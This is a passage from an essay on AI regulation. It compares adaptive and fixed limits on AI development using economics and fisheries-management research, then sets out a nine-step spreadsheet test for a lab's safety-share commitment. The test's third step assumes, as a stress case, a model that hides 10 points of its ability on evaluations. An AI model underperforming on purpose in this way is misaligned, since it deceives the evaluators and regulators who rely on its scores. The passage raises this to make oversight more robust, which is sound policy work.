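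The paper also proves that, among the policies with the best worst case, this is the only one the regulator would never want to abandon later, provided the technology has a finite number of possible scales. The regulator avoids the flood-plain problem, in which a government that is free to decide again undermines its own plan, because the speed limit already follows the regulator's best judgment at each date and the regulator's aims never change. A lab that promises to restrain itself may find that its interests change when a rival catches up, and the model doesn't include rivals. The result therefore supports adaptive limits set by an independent body far more than it supports limits that a company sets and adjusts for itself.

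How well an adaptive limit works also depends on what the regulator learns. In their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the adaptive limit becomes an ordinary fixed one if the regulator learns nothing. The missed trigger in the four-rule example is worse than an ordinary fixed limit, because the designers set the starting share low, expecting to get more information later. A drafter who doubts the evaluators should start from the share that would be right without their findings.

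Economists who study pollution permits find that firms respond to an expected rule change before it happens. Pizer and Prest's *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating* (2020) extends Weitzman's comparison of taxes and fixed quantities by letting the government revise its policy over time. If firms can keep permits for later years, today's permit price depends on what they expect the government to do next. For example, a firm that expects tighter limits saves permits now. If firms predict the changes accurately and the government chooses well, the quantity rule gives the best possible result, and a tax can't. If firms predict badly or the government chooses badly, the advantage shifts back towards the tax. The better policy therefore depends on information and expectations, rather than on the relative slopes of marginal costs and benefits, as in Weitzman's comparison.

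A lab that expects a tighter cap on AI training runs may rush to start its largest run before the cap tightens. Expecting a higher safety minimum can help, because a lab that foresees a 25 percent minimum next year will hire researchers this year. This is another reason to give longer notice for a safety minimum than for a training cap.

Fisheries scientists have a more practical way to choose between fixed and adaptive rules, called management strategy evaluation. They build a computer model of a fish stock and use a proposed catch rule to manage it for several simulated decades. The rule is applied to simulated surveys rather than the true number of fish, and these surveys have errors and delays like those of real ones. Such errors and delays matter a great deal when a trigger depends on a survey every second year. The scientists repeat this with many assumptions about how fish grow and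 die, and look for a rule that performs acceptably under nearly all of them. A complicated rule can perform worse than a simple one because it reacts to survey errors.

The results differ largely because people learn different things in each model. In Gan's test, learning how productive safety research is would barely change the best constant share, so a fixed share loses little. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, learning whether the technology is dangerous changes how far anyone should go with it, so a fixed cap loses a lot. Because one restricts the safety share and the other restricts the technology, a drafter can follow both by keeping the safety share simple and mostly fixed, with a planned high start, and adjusting the cap on capability or training compute as evidence arrives. If the evidence is poor, the fishery method is the best of these for working out how much the cap should respond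 to it.

Fishery models draw on decades of catch and survey data, and fish stocks usually recover from a bad year. Models of AI have only a few years of data and no past catastrophe to fit. A simulated test can show that a rule breaks under plausible conditions, but passing the test doesn't show that the rule is safe.

### A test for a drafter to run

The lab with the 15 percent promise could test it as follows. A spreadsheet is enough for most of this.

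1. **Write the rule as a calculation.** For each month, it should give the safety share from the latest test score, the review decisions, the margin and any use of the escape clause. Have two people calculate the same case separately. If they get different shares, the wording is ambiguous.
2. **Choose the paths.** Use the fast, median and slow dates for the milestone: January 2027, late 2027 and the end of 2031. Combine each with quick and slow progress afterwards, and with compute that doubles every six months and every year. That makes 12 paths. On the slow ones the milestone arrives after the promise has ended, and the question is what the lab gave up for it.
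3. **Hide the truth from the rule.** Let the panel see scores that are two months old and several points off. On some runs, drop a test altogether, or let the model hide 10 points of its ability.
4. **Assume that the lab pushes.** It uses the full margin every quarter, delivers its figures on the last permitted day, and asks for a lower minimum whenever a rival gains.
5. **Use more than one theory of safety research.** Count the raw compute, then repeat the test with diminishing returns, with early knowledge that fades, and with spillover.
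6. **Record the result on each path.** Useful measures are the safety work done before the milestone, the months of delay, the services customers lost and the number of times the terms changed. Look at the worst path before the average, which can hide a complete failure on the fast one.
7. **Compare it with simple alternatives.** Run a constant 15 percent, and a high share that falls on a fixed date, through the same paths. Calculate each rule's regret as a percentage of the best result on that path. If the full rule beats the constant share only when every test is on time and accurate, the lab should raise the starting share or drop the trigger.
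8. **Change one term at a time.** Try a floor of 10 percent, a trigger that goes off three months earlier, and a review in June as well as December. Keep a change if it improves the bad paths without ruining the others.
9. **Put the tested range into the commitment.** If the lab tested growth between one and two doublings of compute a year, then three doublings in a year should bring the next review forward. The panel should rerun the test at every review with the new data, and publish the spreadsheet so that critics can try paths the lab didn't think of.
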